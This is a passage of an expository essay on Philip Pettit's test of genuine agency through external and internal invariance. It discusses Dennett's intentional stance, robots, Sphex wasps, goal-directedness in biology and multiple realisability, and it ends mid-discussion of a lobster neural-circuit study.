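# Invariance as a Test of Genuine Agency

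## What it means to treat a system as an agent

In the philosophy of mind and action, an agent is a system organised to pursue purposes according to representations of its environment. Human beings are the standard example. Dogs, robots, companies and courts are less certain examples, and disputes about them tend to lead back to the more basic question of what we claim about a system when we call it an agent.

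A woman reaches for a cup because she wants coffee and sees the cup. A physiologist could describe the same event without mentioning wanting: light from the cup strikes her retinas, activity spreads from the visual areas of her brain to the motor areas, motor neurons fire, and her arm muscles contract. This explanation doesn't need a want to complete it. The first description may report a further fact about the woman, or it may only summarize the second, which is useful because nobody can follow all those neurons.

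One event can have several descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives an example from the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose work shaped the modern theory of action. You turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar. On their view, this is a single event, intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". Both descriptions belong to the vocabulary of action. The cup is a harder case because the physiologist's vocabulary contains no actions and seems adequate without them.

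A purpose is a state that inclines a system to bring about some condition, such as having coffee. A representation is a state that stands for how things are and guides the system in pursuing its purposes. Desires and beliefs are the familiar human examples, but the broader terms don't imply that the system is conscious or has a language. A disposition is a readiness to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A system can have a disposition even if those conditions never arise, just as a glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. A realiser is the lower-level state, such as a configuration of neurons, that plays the role of a purpose or representation on a given occasion.

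### The purposive-representational pattern

The philosopher Philip Pettit based his account of agency on these notions in a 2009 paper on the reality of group agents. A system shows what he calls a purposive-representational pattern when its actual and possible behaviour promotes some set of purposes according to some set of representations.

The words "and possible" matter because any single movement fits many pairs of purpose and representation. The woman's reach fits wanting coffee and believing the cup is full, but it fits equally well with wanting to do the washing-up and believing the cup is empty. The two pairs differ mostly in what she would do in situations that may never come about. If she found the cup empty, for example, she would go to the coffee pot in the first case and to the sink in the second. Luck could also explain even a long record of actual behaviour, since a thing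 can end up in the right place several times running without any tendency to get there. A claim about possible behaviour rules out luck because it covers the system's dispositions as well as its history.

On Pettit's account, an observer infers a system's purposes from the outcomes it reliably achieves, and its representations from the adjustments it makes along the way. Suppose someone slides the cup to the left while the woman is reaching for it, and her hand turns left. Or suppose someone hides it behind the milk, and she moves the milk. The outcome stays the same each time, which is evidence of what she is after. Her movements vary with the position of the cup, which is evidence that something in her registers where it is. Neither inference is secure without the other, because what counts as a success and what counts as an adjustment both depend on what the observer takes her to be pursuing.

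This would be an empty exercise if an observer could save any interpretation by inventing a strange enough belief, such as that the woman wanted tea and believed she could get it by reaching towards coffee. Standards of rationality limit such inventions, and Pettit distinguishes three dimensions of them. The first concerns how attitudes relate to evidence. A system has evidential reliability if its representations form and lapse as the evidence requires, so that the woman stops representing the cup as on the table once she sees someone carry it off. The second concerns how attitudes relate to action. A system has executive reliability if its actions tend to achieve its purposes when its representations are correct. If the woman reaches for a cup that turns out to be a photograph, she fails to get coffee because her representation is wrong, which doesn't count against her executive reliability.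 The third concerns how attitudes relate to one another. An observer can't make definite predictions about a system that represents the cup as both full and empty, or that pursues two purposes it can't achieve together.

All human beings sometimes fall short of these standards. The definition requires only that the behaviour be orderly enough to make sense in terms of a set of purposes and representations.

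### Roles and the states that fill them

So far the account describes behaviour and the dispositions behind it, not the internal machinery. That fits well with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what normally causes it, how it combines with other states, and what behaviour results. On this view, the woman's belief that the cup is in front of her is whatever state the sight of the cup normally produces in her and that, together with her desire for coffee, makes her reach for it, regardless of what that state is made of. The standard theory of agency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, is similar. It holds that a being can act intentionally because its desires, beliefs and intentions work together in such a way that they would produce fitting movements, and would not do so by an accidental route.

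If mental states are roles, different things can fill them, which philosophers call multiple realisability. One kind of higher-level state may have different realisers in different systems, such as a person and an octopus, and in a single system at different times. The woman can want coffee on Monday and Tuesday without the same neurons doing the same thing both mornings.

The dependence in the other direction is stricter. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does too. The picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels, since you cannot change the picture without changing at least one pixel. On most functionalist views, two physically identical people with identical surroundings and histories likewise cannot differ in what they want or believe.

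Supervenience means that purposes can't vary independently of the physical facts, but it also gives the sceptic an argument. If the physical facts settle the facts about purposes, someone who knew all the physical facts would seem to have nothing left to learn.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways an observer can predict what a system will do. An observer taking the physical stance works from the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. An observer taking the design stance ignores the material details and assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do, as nearly everyone does with a computer. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online commentary on Dennett's chapter "True Believers", quotes his procedure for this third stance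 at length. The observer works out what beliefs the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. As a first approximation, the observer assumes that the system believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that estimate as needed.

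Predicting a system's behavior can take far less work when we treat it as an agent. Dennett (1991) points out in *Real Patterns* that if you throw a brick at somebody, it is easy to predict that he will duck, but hopeless to predict it by tracing the photons from brick to eyeball and the neurotransmitters from optic nerve to motor nerve.

Dennett held that being a genuine believer is just being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. The Stanford entry calls this position instrumentalist because, on this view, predictive success determines when to ascribe mental states. Most defenders of the standard theory of agency, however, think the ascription is appropriate only if the system has the right internal states with the right representational contents. They have some reason for caution, because people readily see agency where there is none. In 1944 the psychologists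 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that viewers described the movements of animated shapes in terms of what the shapes wanted and believed.

Dennett did not think his position made agency a matter of taste. He imagined Martians intelligent enough to predict all of human life from microphysics, without ever treating a person as a believer. He argued that they would make no errors of prediction but would still miss a pattern that is objectively there. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes from the same material that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, only a fact about how well the stance works for a given observer. That seems to go further than Dennett's 1991 paper, in which a pattern can exist even if nobody can find it.

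### When a pattern is real

In "Real Patterns", Dennett tries to say what makes a pattern real and not merely apparent. He begins with six small frames of black and white dots, all printed by the same program. In each frame, the program printed ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars. It also added random noise, more in some frames than in others. The bars are obvious in some frames, visible through heavy speckle in others, and completely hidden in the last.

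You can always transmit a frame to someone by listing its dots one by one, which takes 900 bits. If the frame is nearly clean, you can use fewer bits by describing the bars and then listing the exceptions. This is the basis of the criterion that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than the full listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Dennett took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing shorter than the series itself can specify it.

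The amount of noise a pattern can tolerate can be calculated. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so listing nine exceptions takes about ninety bits, far fewer than the 900 needed for the full listing. Listing ninety exceptions takes about 900 bits, which saves nothing. More efficient codes need fewer bits than a plain list of exceptions. If each dot independently has one chance in four of being the wrong colour, the best possible code still needs only about 730 bits on average. At one chance in two it needs all 900, and by the criterion the bars are no longer there. So "real, but noisy" has an exact meaning for the frames, and Dennett wants to apply that meaning to beliefs and desires, which also give imperfect predictions.

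He moves from dots to minds using the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off, and a single rule determines its next state. A cell with exactly two neighbours that are on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and any other cell is off. This rule is the grid's entire physics, so anyone who applies it can predict the grid's future without error. Yet people who watch the grid for a while stop talking about cells and start talking about "gliders", five-cell shapes that travel diagonally, and "eaters", which destroy gliders. Predictions in these terms are quick but risky, since stray debris can break a glider.

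In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer out of such parts and program it to play chess. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about ten trillion cells, enough to fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. An observer who guessed that the machine was playing chess could work out the best move for White and use it to predict the state of a huge array of cells many thousands of steps ahead. The prediction could fail if the program played badly or debris drifted in, but the alternative is to compute trillions of cells through all those steps.

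The example also bears on Dennett's disagreement with Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour reflects a cleaner pattern of structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett thought such structures might exist, but that the pattern in behaviour does not depend on them. Many small processes, none of which resembles a belief, might together produce behaviour close to the rational ideal, because evolution and learning favour systems that behave that way. If he is right, we can doubt that there are sentences in the woman's head without doubting that she wants coffee.

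The criterion is also permissive. Two observers can find different patterns in the same data, one simple but error-prone and the other complicated but more accurate, and both can make money by betting on what comes next. Dennett accepts that there may be no grounds for calling one right and the other wrong. Someone who hoped to learn whether the woman really has a purpose may feel that he concedes too much.

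### The charge that agents are theoretical fictions

Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are useful simplifications but strictly false, since the Earth and the Moon are not point masses. Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real, since the resultant of the forces does act through a point. Dennett responded with the example of the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he had ever lost. This point is as well defined as any centre of gravity, but it is useless for representing real forces. He suggested that scientists call some abstract objects real because they are useful in this way.

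A sceptic can accept all of this and still call agents fictions. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, considers the charge that group agents are theoretical fictions, meaning that postulating them serves no indispensable role in a theory of the social world. This differs from the views that talk of a group's agency is a metaphor or that the agency belongs in the first place to particular individuals. The same charge applies just as easily to a single person, with neurons in place of members. The sceptic can grant that it is convenient to say that the woman wants coffee, but claims that we could drop the statement and lose only the convenience.

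Dennett's criterion does not obviously answer this. The full listing of a frame is long but complete, and the short description adds no information to it. If agency is a pattern only in that sense, the physiologist with her complete record of the neurons is like someone who has all 900 dots. She has done more work than necessary, but she has not missed any of the data.

Pettit's answer, in outline, is that the purposive-representational pattern is invariant, meaning that it persists when the system's circumstances change (external invariance) and when the internal states that realise it change (internal invariance). The woman would still have got her coffee if the cup had been further to the left, or if somewhat different neurons had been at work. A record of what her neurons did this morning contains neither fact. Ignoring the pattern therefore loses information about her, so a description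 of the pattern is more than a summary of that record. The definition had to include possible behaviour because a claim of invariance is about what would happen in cases other than the actual one, and even a complete list of actual states does not include those cases.

The sceptic can reply that a complete neuronal theory, unlike a record of one morning, would also imply what the woman would have done if the cup had been further to the left, or in any other position, and for any other arrangement of neurons. The theory would imply each of these results separately, though, without showing that they are all cases of getting coffee. Much of the argument over the invariance test is about whether that common feature is further information or only a convenient label for the results.

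Pettit devised the test for the dispute over group agents, but he argued for it first in the case of individuals. Philosophers still contest both applications. Krzysztof Posłajko defends a minimal non-realism about belief in *Unreal Beliefs*, and Tadeusz Zawidzki has replied that his arguments fail to exclude some versions of realism. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, returns to the question of whether group agents are fictions and opposes the realism that Pettit defends with Christian List. Pettit's decision to start with individuals still puts some pressure on his critics, because anyone who accepts invariance as the mark of agency in the woman at the table needs a further reason to deny that a company that shows it is also an agent.

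## Stability when circumstances change

The woman at the table would still have got her coffee if the cup had stood further to the left. Pettit's notion of external invariance, which he also calls contextual resilience or situational robustness, extends that claim from one alternative position to a range of circumstances. Across that range, what the system does continues to fit its goals and how it represents things. Its movements must change to maintain that fit, because the reach that lifts a cup in one place would knock it over in another.

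### A robot in the kitchen

In his 2014 paper on whether group agents are fictions, Pettit describes a kitchen robot that puts fallen objects in a bin. Suppose a spoon falls near the sink, and the robot picks it up and drops it in the bin. That shows very little about whether the robot is an agent, because a machine on a fixed path that closed its gripper at one spot and opened it at another would have done the same.

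We learn more by changing the circumstances. We can drop the spoon by the door, drop a cup instead, or put a chair in the way. If the robot takes another route or widens its grip, and the object ends up in the bin each time, its movements have varied while the result has stayed the same. The machine that follows a fixed path would fail as soon as a spoon landed somewhere else.

Pettit excuses some of the robot's failures. In the dark it has no evidence that a spoon is there, so evidential reliability doesn't require it to represent one. With flat batteries it can't act on the representations it has. If it tries to pick up a picture of a spoon, it has formed a false representation from misleading evidence, and its reaching makes sense given that representation.

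The picture is the least straightforward of these excuses. If the robot reaches for pictures of spoons as readily as for spoons, its internal state might stand for "spoon or picture of a spoon" and be correct both times. The robot's next actions can help settle this. If its gripper closes on flat paper and it stops treating the spot as a place where a spoon is lying, its state has ended in response to new evidence, and it makes sense to say that it had mistaken the picture for a spoon. If it keeps scraping at the paper until its batteries run out, that excuse looks much weaker.

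In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) uses a similar robot, which stands fallen bottles, cups and glasses upright on a table. It has to adjust to each object's size, shape, distance and direction. To do that, he argues, it must register the details of each situation, which means that its perceptual inputs must change its state and the changed state must then shape its behaviour as it acts. This is how he argues from flexible behaviour to representation.

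### Why purposes and representations require it

Pettit argues that external invariance is part of the concepts of purpose and representation, rather than an extra test that some purposes and representations pass and others fail. Suppose the kitchen robot has an internal state that switches on at eight every morning, whatever is on the floor. That state wouldn't represent a cup by the sink, even if somebody happened to drop a cup there at eight every morning. A state represents that something is so only if the state forms when there is evidence for it and lapses when the evidence goes.

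A similar condition holds for purposes. A state is the purpose of getting things into the bin only if it prompts the robot to act differently when it represents its surroundings differently. For example, the robot might turn left when it represents the spoon as on its left, and right when it represents the spoon as on its right. If a state made the robot roll forward no matter what the robot represented, we could at most call it a purpose of rolling forward.

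External invariance follows from these two conditions. When circumstances change and the evidence reveals the change, the system's representations change too. Its acts then change to suit its purposes, and if the representations are correct and the machinery works, the system still tends to achieve those purposes. So a system with no external invariance would have no purposes or representations in this sense.

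Human beings seem to break both conditions. A man may go on believing that his neighbours spy on him whatever the evidence, and a woman may want world peace and never do anything about it. We don't usually conclude that he lacks the belief or that she lacks the desire. Perhaps these states count as a belief and a desire because they belong to minds in which most other states respond to evidence and guide action. The man draws his curtains when he thinks the neighbours are in and opens them when he thinks they are out. A very simple system has no such background of other states. Pettit allows that an agent could have only one goal, and the conditions would have to hold almost without exception for such an agent.

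The argument shows that a system with purposes and representations will have external invariance, but it leaves open whether a system with external invariance must have them.

### Patterns that break easily

Pettit contrasts the robot with a figure in the Game of Life, the grid on which gliders travel and eaters destroy them. An eater never moves to meet its prey, though an observer might easily mistake it for a predator. A glider that arrives on a slightly different path may wreck it. A glider will cross an empty grid from any starting point, because the same rule holds everywhere, but it can't steer round a stray cell in its way. The grid doesn't cause these limits, since Dennett's imaginary chess machine would consist of the same kind of cells and would still answer each of its opponent's moves with a fitting one.

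The sunflower is a harder case because it does adjust, moving to keep facing the sun, yet Pettit thinks it implausible to count it as an agent. If the sun had been further west, the plant would have turned further west, and this claim has the same form as the one about the woman and the cup. Pettit answers that an agent must keep pursuing its goal despite variations that are intuitively more significant than changes in the angle of the sun. The sunflower responds to one kind of variation in one way, whereas the robot copes with several kinds of variation and combines several kinds of movement. This makes external invariance a matter of degree, and deciding how much variation is enough depends a good deal on intuition.

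Pettit also discusses some people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. No one is able or willing to attempt a rescue alone, but they all see that they could form a chain, and they do so and save the child. Pettit denies that they make up a group agent, even though they have acted together for a shared goal. Suppose a life raft had been lying nearby, or they had all met on a hike and the child had got stuck on a crumbling cliff. Nothing in the group's organisation settles what it would have done in either case. We could only try to work out what plan, if any, such helpful individuals would have hit on. A company or a club, by contrast, has procedures for making plans, so there is a fact, even if partly indeterminate, about how it would respond to a range of situations.

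But helpful people would very probably have used the raft, so the child's rescue may be as stable an outcome as the spoon's arrival in the bin. If so, a stable outcome isn't enough for Pettit, and the stability must also come from how the supposed agent is organised. He has good reason to require this. Otherwise a tidy person's broom would be an agent, because the floor would end up clean whatever fell on it.

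### The Sphex wasp

The best-known example of a fragile pattern is the nesting behaviour of digger wasps of the genus *Sphex*. A female paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again. In the usual version of the story, someone did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

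Dennett first quoted this story in 1973, from a 1963 book on the brain by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, and he kept returning to it for thirty years. Keijzer (2013) records in *The Sphex story* that Dennett first used it as an example of a mechanistic explanation that leaves out intentions, and later to express a fear about free will, namely that we may be like the wasp in less obvious ways. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. The story looks like a perfect example of a failure of external invariance. In it, the wasp seems to be a careful mother making sure that her nest is safe, until one small change in her circumstances exposes a fixed sequence of movements.

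Keijzer traced the story back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the observation in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and she went down alone every time. Other wasps in her colony were just as persistent. But when he tried the same trick on another colony of the same species, the first wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials, and her neighbours also learned to do the same, some sooner than others. At another site the trick worked every time. Fabre decided that the quicker wasps were the exception, but gave no reason.

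The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham then tested a related species and saw a wasp give up her extra visits after four moves on one day and after seven on another. Wooldridge's likely source, a 1931 popular biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, gives both Fabre's result and the Peckhams' in the same paragraph. Wooldridge repeated only Fabre's result and left out his name, which made the story hard to check.

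Later results were just as mixed. Gerard Baerends (1941) got up to twenty repetitions from a species that hunts caterpillars, and Walter Teschner (1959) got no more than three or four from a closely related species. Jane Brockmann (1985) ran the most systematic test, on 31 wasps. She moved each wasp's prey in random order to as many as fifteen positions up to eight centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up searching, and four did not finish for other reasons.

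The visit inside may also have a purpose. Teschner noticed that some wasps use it to turn round so they can come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought the wasps repositioned the prey and went in again because prey can easily get stuck in the burrow if they pull it in backwards.

Keijzer quotes two philosophers, Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, who knew that the wasp example was in doubt but answered in a footnote that the general idea was clear enough anyway. He wonders whether we should settle questions about cognition by looking for examples that fit our theories. His complaint is fair against anyone who uses the wasp as evidence about insects. But an imaginary wasp can illustrate the claim about agency as well as a real one, because the claim is conditional. If a creature's apparently purposeful behaviour failed whenever its situation changed a little, that would be a reason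 to deny that it had the purpose.

The real wasps make the test harder to apply. Even the twelve that never broke out of the routine kept finding prey in new places and bringing it back to the entrance, so their behaviour was rigid in one respect and externally invariant in another. Baerends also found that a wasp looks after several nests at once, checks the larva and the remaining caterpillars in a single inspection, and adjusts how much food she brings for the rest of that day and even the next. This looks much more like a representation guiding a purpose. An observer who studies only one step of one routine can make almost any agent look like a mechanism. Keijzer suggests that this is part of the story's appeal, since the wasp stops seeming like an agent just when the experimenter seems to control her completely.

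### Failures with a cause and failures without one

All agents fail sometimes, so the test needs a way to decide which failures count against a system. Pettit's answer is systematic perturbability, meaning that departures from the pattern come mostly from identifiable interfering factors rather than random noise.

Two kitchen robots might each get eight objects out of ten into the bin. One fails whenever the kitchen is dark and never otherwise, while the other fails two times in ten at random. If we leave the lights on, the first robot will succeed with all of the next ten objects, but the second has only about an 11 percent chance of doing so. When the first robot misses a spoon in the dark, its failure is consistent with a firm disposition to put fallen objects in the bin, because it would have picked the spoon up with the lights on. No change we could have made would have ensured that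 the second robot picked up a spoon it missed.

Dennett's frames of dots can be used to measure the difference between scattered failures and failures that share a cause. Listing ninety scattered exceptions takes as many bits as listing every dot in the frame. But if the ninety wrong dots fill a rectangle, two opposite corners identify them all in about twenty bits, and the bars are still an efficient description of the frame. Failures that share a cause do similarly little damage to a pattern, because one short clause ("except in the dark") covers all of them.

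This also suggests that an interfering factor is "identifiable" only if we can describe it in general terms and recognise it when it recurs. If every event has a physical cause, so does each of the second robot's failures, and a patient enough engineer might find all the causes. But if each failure had a different cause, she would have as many causes as failures, and none of them would count as an identifiable factor.

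Only random failure to achieve a purpose counts against agency, not randomness in the means. An animal that zigzags unpredictably, for example, may escape a predator more reliably by doing so.

### Normal conditions

Excusing failures can be abused. Someone could claim that a stone on a hillside aims to reach the top and that gravity keeps interfering. Gravity is identifiable, and it explains every one of the stone's failures. If anything can count as interference, everything is an agent and the test is trivial.

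In his 2023 paper, Pettit therefore requires an agent to be reliable at least "when circumstances are normal by independent criteria". We can tell that a robot with a camera needs light without first checking whether it succeeded today. We have no comparable reason to regard the absence of gravity as normal for stones, and would do so only to save the claim that the stone has a purpose.

It isn't always easy to tell whether a failure is due to interference or to imperfect reliability. Pettit mentions that his table-top robot may knock an object at the edge of the table to the floor. But every table has edges, so it seems more natural to call the robot a little clumsy, and imperfectly reliable even in normal conditions, than to count the edge as an interference.

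The wasps show that the requirement can change a verdict. Fabre held that instincts are perfectly adapted to natural conditions and fail only in artificial ones. On that view, we should excuse the wasp's repetitions, because naturalists don't normally interfere with her prey. But Brockmann found six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp comes back out, and Teschner watched wasps on sandy slopes, where caterpillars often slide away by themselves. On a steep slope, one of his wasps failed six times to grab her caterpillar quickly enough. On the seventh attempt she took it by the middle, pulled it up above the entrance, braked it with her legs while she turned round, and got it in. If displaced prey is an ordinary hazard, the repetitions count somewhat against the wasps that get stuck in them, and this wasp's success counts in her favour.

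The standard is less clear for organised groups. Pettit asks a group agent to adjust only within the range of situations it is organised to cope with. If the only way to identify that range is to see where the group succeeds, the criterion is not independent of the group's success. A critic could reasonably ask for other evidence of the range, such as the group's written rules.

### Persistence and plasticity

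Philosophers and biologists looked for signs of purpose in stable outcomes long before Pettit did. The idea was popular in the middle of the twentieth century, partly because of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Richard Braithwaite developed a concept of plasticity in 1947, and Kodaj bases his definition of goal-directedness on it in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) explains Ernest Nagel's 1977 version. A goal-directed system has plasticity if it can reach its goal by different pathways and from different starting points. It has persistence if it keeps to its goal despite outside disturbances by making internal adjustments that compensate for them. Nagel's example is the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 percent.

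A marble in a bowl also seems to qualify. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever you release it, and returns there if you flick it. Nagel added a condition called orthogonality to exclude such cases. He took it from Gerd Sommerhoff, and Okasha finds it somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the response that compensates for it must be able to vary independently, so that the system has to coordinate them. The marble's position determines the force that pulls it back by simple physics. The amount of water you drink doesn't determine what your kidneys do in the same way, and they respond appropriately only because of how the body is organised.

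Nagel's condition differs from Pettit's mainly in that it doesn't mention representations. It covers processes inside an organism as well as the behaviour of whole systems, so Nagel counts the regulation of blood water as goal-directed, even though nobody would call the system that regulates it an agent. How much the two conditions differ depends on what counts as a representation. Pettit allows various kinds, and requires only that inputs change the system's state and that this state then guide its behaviour. The body has to detect how concentrated the blood is in order to correct it, so on this undemanding notion of representation, Pettit may need a further reason to exclude the regulating system, just as he needs one for the sunflower.

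An older example also shows why an observer should vary the circumstances. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. As Okasha recounts, Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. In nature, keeping the light constant also keeps the oxygen supply constant, but an experimenter with a lamp can change the light alone. Okasha thinks the movement more likely benefits the plankton by helping them avoid predators, but he accepts that a behaviour's goal and its function can differ in this way.

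Recent philosophers of biology have returned to persistence and plasticity to argue that all organisms are agents. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda defines persistence as holding to a course despite disturbances, and plasticity as changing course to accommodate them. For example, if a gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah chasing it would have turned left. In general, if the goal had required a different act, the system would have performed that act, other things being equal.

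Pettit could accept all of this about cheetahs, but he and Fulda disagree about amoebae and robots. Fulda doesn't require mental representation, so he counts an amoeba hunting other single-celled organisms as an agent, but he does require that the goals be the system's own. For him, a guided missile is purposive but not an agent because its designers gave it its goal, and the kitchen robot would presumably fail for the same reason. Pettit accepts goals from design as readily as goals from selection. Fulda's definition also includes the ability to reach a goal through different mechanisms, which Pettit treats separately as internal invariance.

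Okasha raises a more general doubt about this tradition by questioning whether goal-directedness is a natural kind, that is, a grouping that exists in nature independently of how we describe it. Nagel and his opponents assumed they knew which processes were goal-directed, and they tested their definitions against those judgements. Pettit faces a version of this problem, since he relies on the judgement that sunflowers are not agents to decide how much variation an agent must cope with.

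### Perceptual constancy

The philosopher Tyler Burge uses a different kind of invariance to distinguish representation from mere sensitivity. A lump of coal in bright sunlight can send more light to your eye than a sheet of white paper in deep shade, yet you see the coal as black and the paper as white. Psychologists use the term perceptual constancy when perception continues to represent a feature of the world as the same while the stimulation reaching the senses changes a great deal. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge treats such constancies as the mark of perceptual representation. A system that merely registered the strength of the light, without representing the surface it came from, would treat the sunlit coal as brighter than the paper.

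Burge is concerned with how perception represents some feature of the environment in the same way as stimulation varies, while Pettit is concerned with how a system keeps pursuing a purpose as its situation varies. A system can have some of Pettit's invariance without any of Burge's. Many bacteria swim towards food by moving on while its concentration rises and changing direction at random when it falls. They reach food from many starting points, although they respond only to the chemicals at their own surface. Burge would deny that they perceive anything, but he doesn't make perception a condition of agency, so he doesn't deny that very simple organisms can act.

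The kitchen robot could meet or fail Burge's standard for representation, depending on how it finds spoons. If it looks for a patch of a certain brightness, its inputs change its state and its state guides its wheels, which is all Pettit explicitly requires of a representation. But it will lose the spoon when a cloud dims the light. To keep finding spoons in both daylight and lamplight, and from different angles, it would need something like perceptual constancy.

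## Stability when the inner workings change

When a robot recognises a spoon in both daylight and lamplight, its camera delivers different images, which put its circuits into different states. The same representation may therefore be realised by different internal states at different times. Pettit's test covers this kind of change too. A system has internal invariance, which he also calls variable realisation or internal robustness, if its purposive-representational pattern persists when the internal states that realise it change.

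Internal invariance covers only some changes, since nobody expects the woman at the table to go on wanting coffee after losing half her brain. Within that range, her whole pattern of behavior has to stay the same, including what she would have done if things had been different. Suppose other neurons would still have carried her hand to the cup where it stood, but would have left her groping at the empty table if someone had moved the cup. The change of neurons would then have broken the pattern, even though she would still have reached the cup where it stood.

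### Three kinds of variation

Philosophers who call mental states multiply realisable may mean any of three things. Two differently built systems may share a state, like the person and the octopus. A single system may use different realisers on different occasions, as the woman may on Monday and Tuesday, while remaining able to use either. Or a system may permanently lose one realiser and acquire another, as when brain cells die and other cells take over their function.

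Repeating the original conditions shows whether a system has replaced a realiser or only switched between realisers. If the woman's brain only switches, putting her back in Monday's situation should reactivate the neurons she used on Monday. If her brain has replaced them, the same situation will activate new ones.

Pettit needs variation of either sort within a single system. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock keep time by different mechanisms, but neither would keep time without its own. Similarly, we can't learn from the octopus whether the woman would still have wanted coffee if her neurons had been different. Internal invariance doesn't require that other creatures share the state, and it could be missing from every one of a thousand species that do.

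The best-known argument for multiple realisability is Hilary Putnam's. He argued in 1967 that pain is unlikely to be a single kind of brain state, because species with very different brains, including octopuses, can presumably all feel it. Evidence for Putnam's claim and objections to it don't necessarily apply to Pettit's view.

### One cup from many angles

Pettit's own example is an object that an agent sees from changing angles. If the woman walks round the table with her eyes on the cup, the light that reaches her retinas and the activity in her visual system change with every step. She still represents the cup as being on the table the whole time, so this one representation seems to have a long series of realisers.

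The example may not show a change of realiser, because the changing activity might cause the representation rather than realise it. Her retinas and early visual areas may respond differently to each view but feed a later group of cells that responds to the cup in the same way from every side. If those later cells realise the representation, the realiser never changes, and the example illustrates only the perceptual constancy that Burge describes.

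An experiment on monkeys comes closer to what Pettit needs. Crowe, Averbeck and Chafee recorded neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, while monkeys solved an object construction task. The monkeys had to keep track of whether a component lay on the left or the right of a reference object, regardless of where it fell on the retina. While that side stayed the same, neurons with the same spatial preference became active in rapid succession. The set of active neurons changed dramatically, but the information they carried about the side did not.

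Even here, someone could argue that the whole sequence is the realiser, since we don't say that a tune has a different realiser with each note. If the same sequence recurred every time the monkey represented "left", the representation would have one realiser that takes time to unfold. To rule this out, we would need evidence that the sequence itself can change.

### From varying realisers to a reason for citing purposes

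Pettit uses internal invariance against the sceptic who regards talk of purposes as a dispensable summary of talk about neurons. He argues that if a purpose or representation always had the same realiser, there would be no reason to cite it in an explanation instead of the realiser. In agents the realiser varies, so there is a reason to cite the purpose or representation.

The conclusion doesn't follow. You can't buy milk at a shop that is shut, but that doesn't mean you can buy it whenever the shop is open, since the milk may have sold out. The argument also needs the premise that when the realiser varies and the behaviour stays the same, citing the purpose conveys something that citing the realiser leaves out. Pettit and the philosopher Frank Jackson defend such a premise with their account of program explanation, on which a higher-level state can explain an effect by ensuring that some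 realiser or other will produce it.

The premise about a constant realiser is plausible at first sight. If wanting coffee always went with the firing of one group of neurons, and always would, the want and the firing would seem to be one state with two names, as water and H2O are one substance. An explanation that cited the firing would then leave out little except a name. The "and always would" is needed because the same neurons might fire every morning of the woman's life even though others would have worked equally well. In that case her want would have internal invariance, although the neurons involved never actually varied.

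But Pettit's premise seems too strong. Suppose a chess computer always stores a given position in the same memory cells and in the same code. An engineer could explain a move by citing the contents of those cells. If we instead explain it by the computer's purpose of protecting its queen, we also indicate what the computer would have done against other attacks, which would have filled the cells differently. So external invariance may give us a reason to cite the purpose even when each representation has a fixed realiser. This weakens Pettit's premise but supports his conclusion.

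On one reading, almost anything satisfies the premise that realisers vary in agents. Different electrons move through the chess computer's memory from one second to the next, and a puddle keeps its shape while its molecules move. If realisers are arrangements of particles, nearly every lasting thing has some internal invariance, and the test does little to distinguish agents from other things. But the chess computer may have no internal invariance if realisers are the contents of memory cells. For animals, the interesting question is whether realisers vary at the scale of neurons and circuits.

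### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Biologists use the term degeneracy when different structures can do the same job. The best-known example in a neural circuit comes from the lobster's stomach, where a small cluster of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order about every one and a half seconds. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the properties of such a circuit must be set to produce the right rhythm.

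They used a computer model with three neurons and seven synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. They chose five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, which gives 150 combinations. They also gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, ranging from no effect to near-complete control of the receiving neuron, which gives 135,000 combinations of strengths for each combination of neurons. They simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

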